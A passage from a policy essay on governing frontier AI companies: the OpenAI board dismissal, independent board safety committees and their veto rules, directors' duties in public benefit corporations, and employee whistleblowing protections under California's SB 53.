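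The episode is weaker evidence about safety decisions than people often assume. A law firm that investigated the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that it had not resulted from concerns about product safety. Dismissing a popular founder is also far more drastic than delaying a model by six weeks, and staff would probably not resign over a delay. The directors made their position harder to defend by giving the public almost no reasons. If an outside auditor had documented a serious problem, the directors could have shown those findings to employees and investors.

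They also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Directors who hear only from the chief executive can't easily check what he tells them.

### What a safety committee would need

The White House Accord of September 2026 asks each company to have an independent board committee that oversees the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The National Law Review points out that the Accord doesn't say how such a committee should work or what it must do about a serious finding.

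Section 301 provides much of what is missing. The committee should hire and dismiss the auditors, and meet them without managers present. It also needs its own budget, which in AI has to include computing power. Without it, a committee that wanted to repeat a worrying test would have to ask for computer time from the managers whose work it was checking.

A board committee's authority over releases depends on what happens when its members can't agree. Suppose a committee has two members, as Anthropic's does, and one of them thinks a model is too dangerous to release. If the committee must vote to stop a release, the model is released on a tie, whereas if the company needs the committee's approval, it isn't. Requiring approval is safer, provided the full board can't simply replace a member who refuses. At OpenAI the committee has to act to stop a release, so the company can go ahead while the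 committee is deadlocked or still reading a long report.

Finally, the committee should have to publish its disagreements with the auditor. If it released a model against the auditor's advice, it could disclose that and explain why, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. The rule on changing accountants shows that companies can tolerate this kind of disclosure. Publishing disagreements would also let outsiders judge the committee, which they can't do with Kolter's committee.

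### Can directors put safety before shareholders?

Ordinary company law gives a board committee some room to give up billions in revenue to protect strangers, despite the common objection that this would breach directors' duties to shareholders. Courts rarely second-guess directors who can connect a decision to the company's long-term interests, and a company that causes a disaster may not survive it. In 2021 a Delaware judge even let Boeing's shareholders sue its directors for failing to monitor aircraft safety. Boeing had an audit committee, but no board committee was responsible for safety until after the second 737 MAX crash.

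The objection is stronger when most of the harm would fall on outsiders, or when someone offers to buy the company. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Musk offered so much that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner.

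Anthropic and OpenAI are both *public benefit corporations*, companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Such a board could refuse Musk's offer or delay a profitable model without breaking the law. In its filing, Anthropic warns investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

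This allows directors to put safety first, but it hardly makes them do so. Only shareholders can sue a Delaware public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, and a court will generally accept any balance of interests that informed directors with no personal stake could reasonably strike. The people a model might harm have no claim under these rules. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it created the Trust because the legal form didn't make directors accountable to the public. OpenAI's terms with Delaware go further, because they require its directors to consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' money, when deciding questions of safety and security.

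### How employees can reach the people who decide

A committee with all these powers could still miss a problem that managers hide from the auditor. Employees often know about such problems. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed more frauds at large American companies than auditors or the SEC did.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to let certain employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must give the employee monthly updates, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, that person doesn't receive it. An employee who sues over retaliation needs to show only that the report contributed to the company's action against them. The company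 must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

The protection has gaps that matter for audits. It mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger may have to rely on weaker general laws. The danger must also be catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A skipped test may be evidence of such a danger without proving it. A quarterly report can also reach the directors weeks after a model has gone on sale.

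In June 2024 a group of current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, asked AI companies for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. SB 53 provides something close to this for the board and regulators. Legislators could extend it to an independent organisation by protecting staff who speak to an outside auditor in confidence, and by giving the auditor the same complaints file that directors receive. The three employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October might still have lost their jobs under such a law if they had shared secrets unrelated to safety. But employees would know whether answering an auditor's question breached confidentiality.
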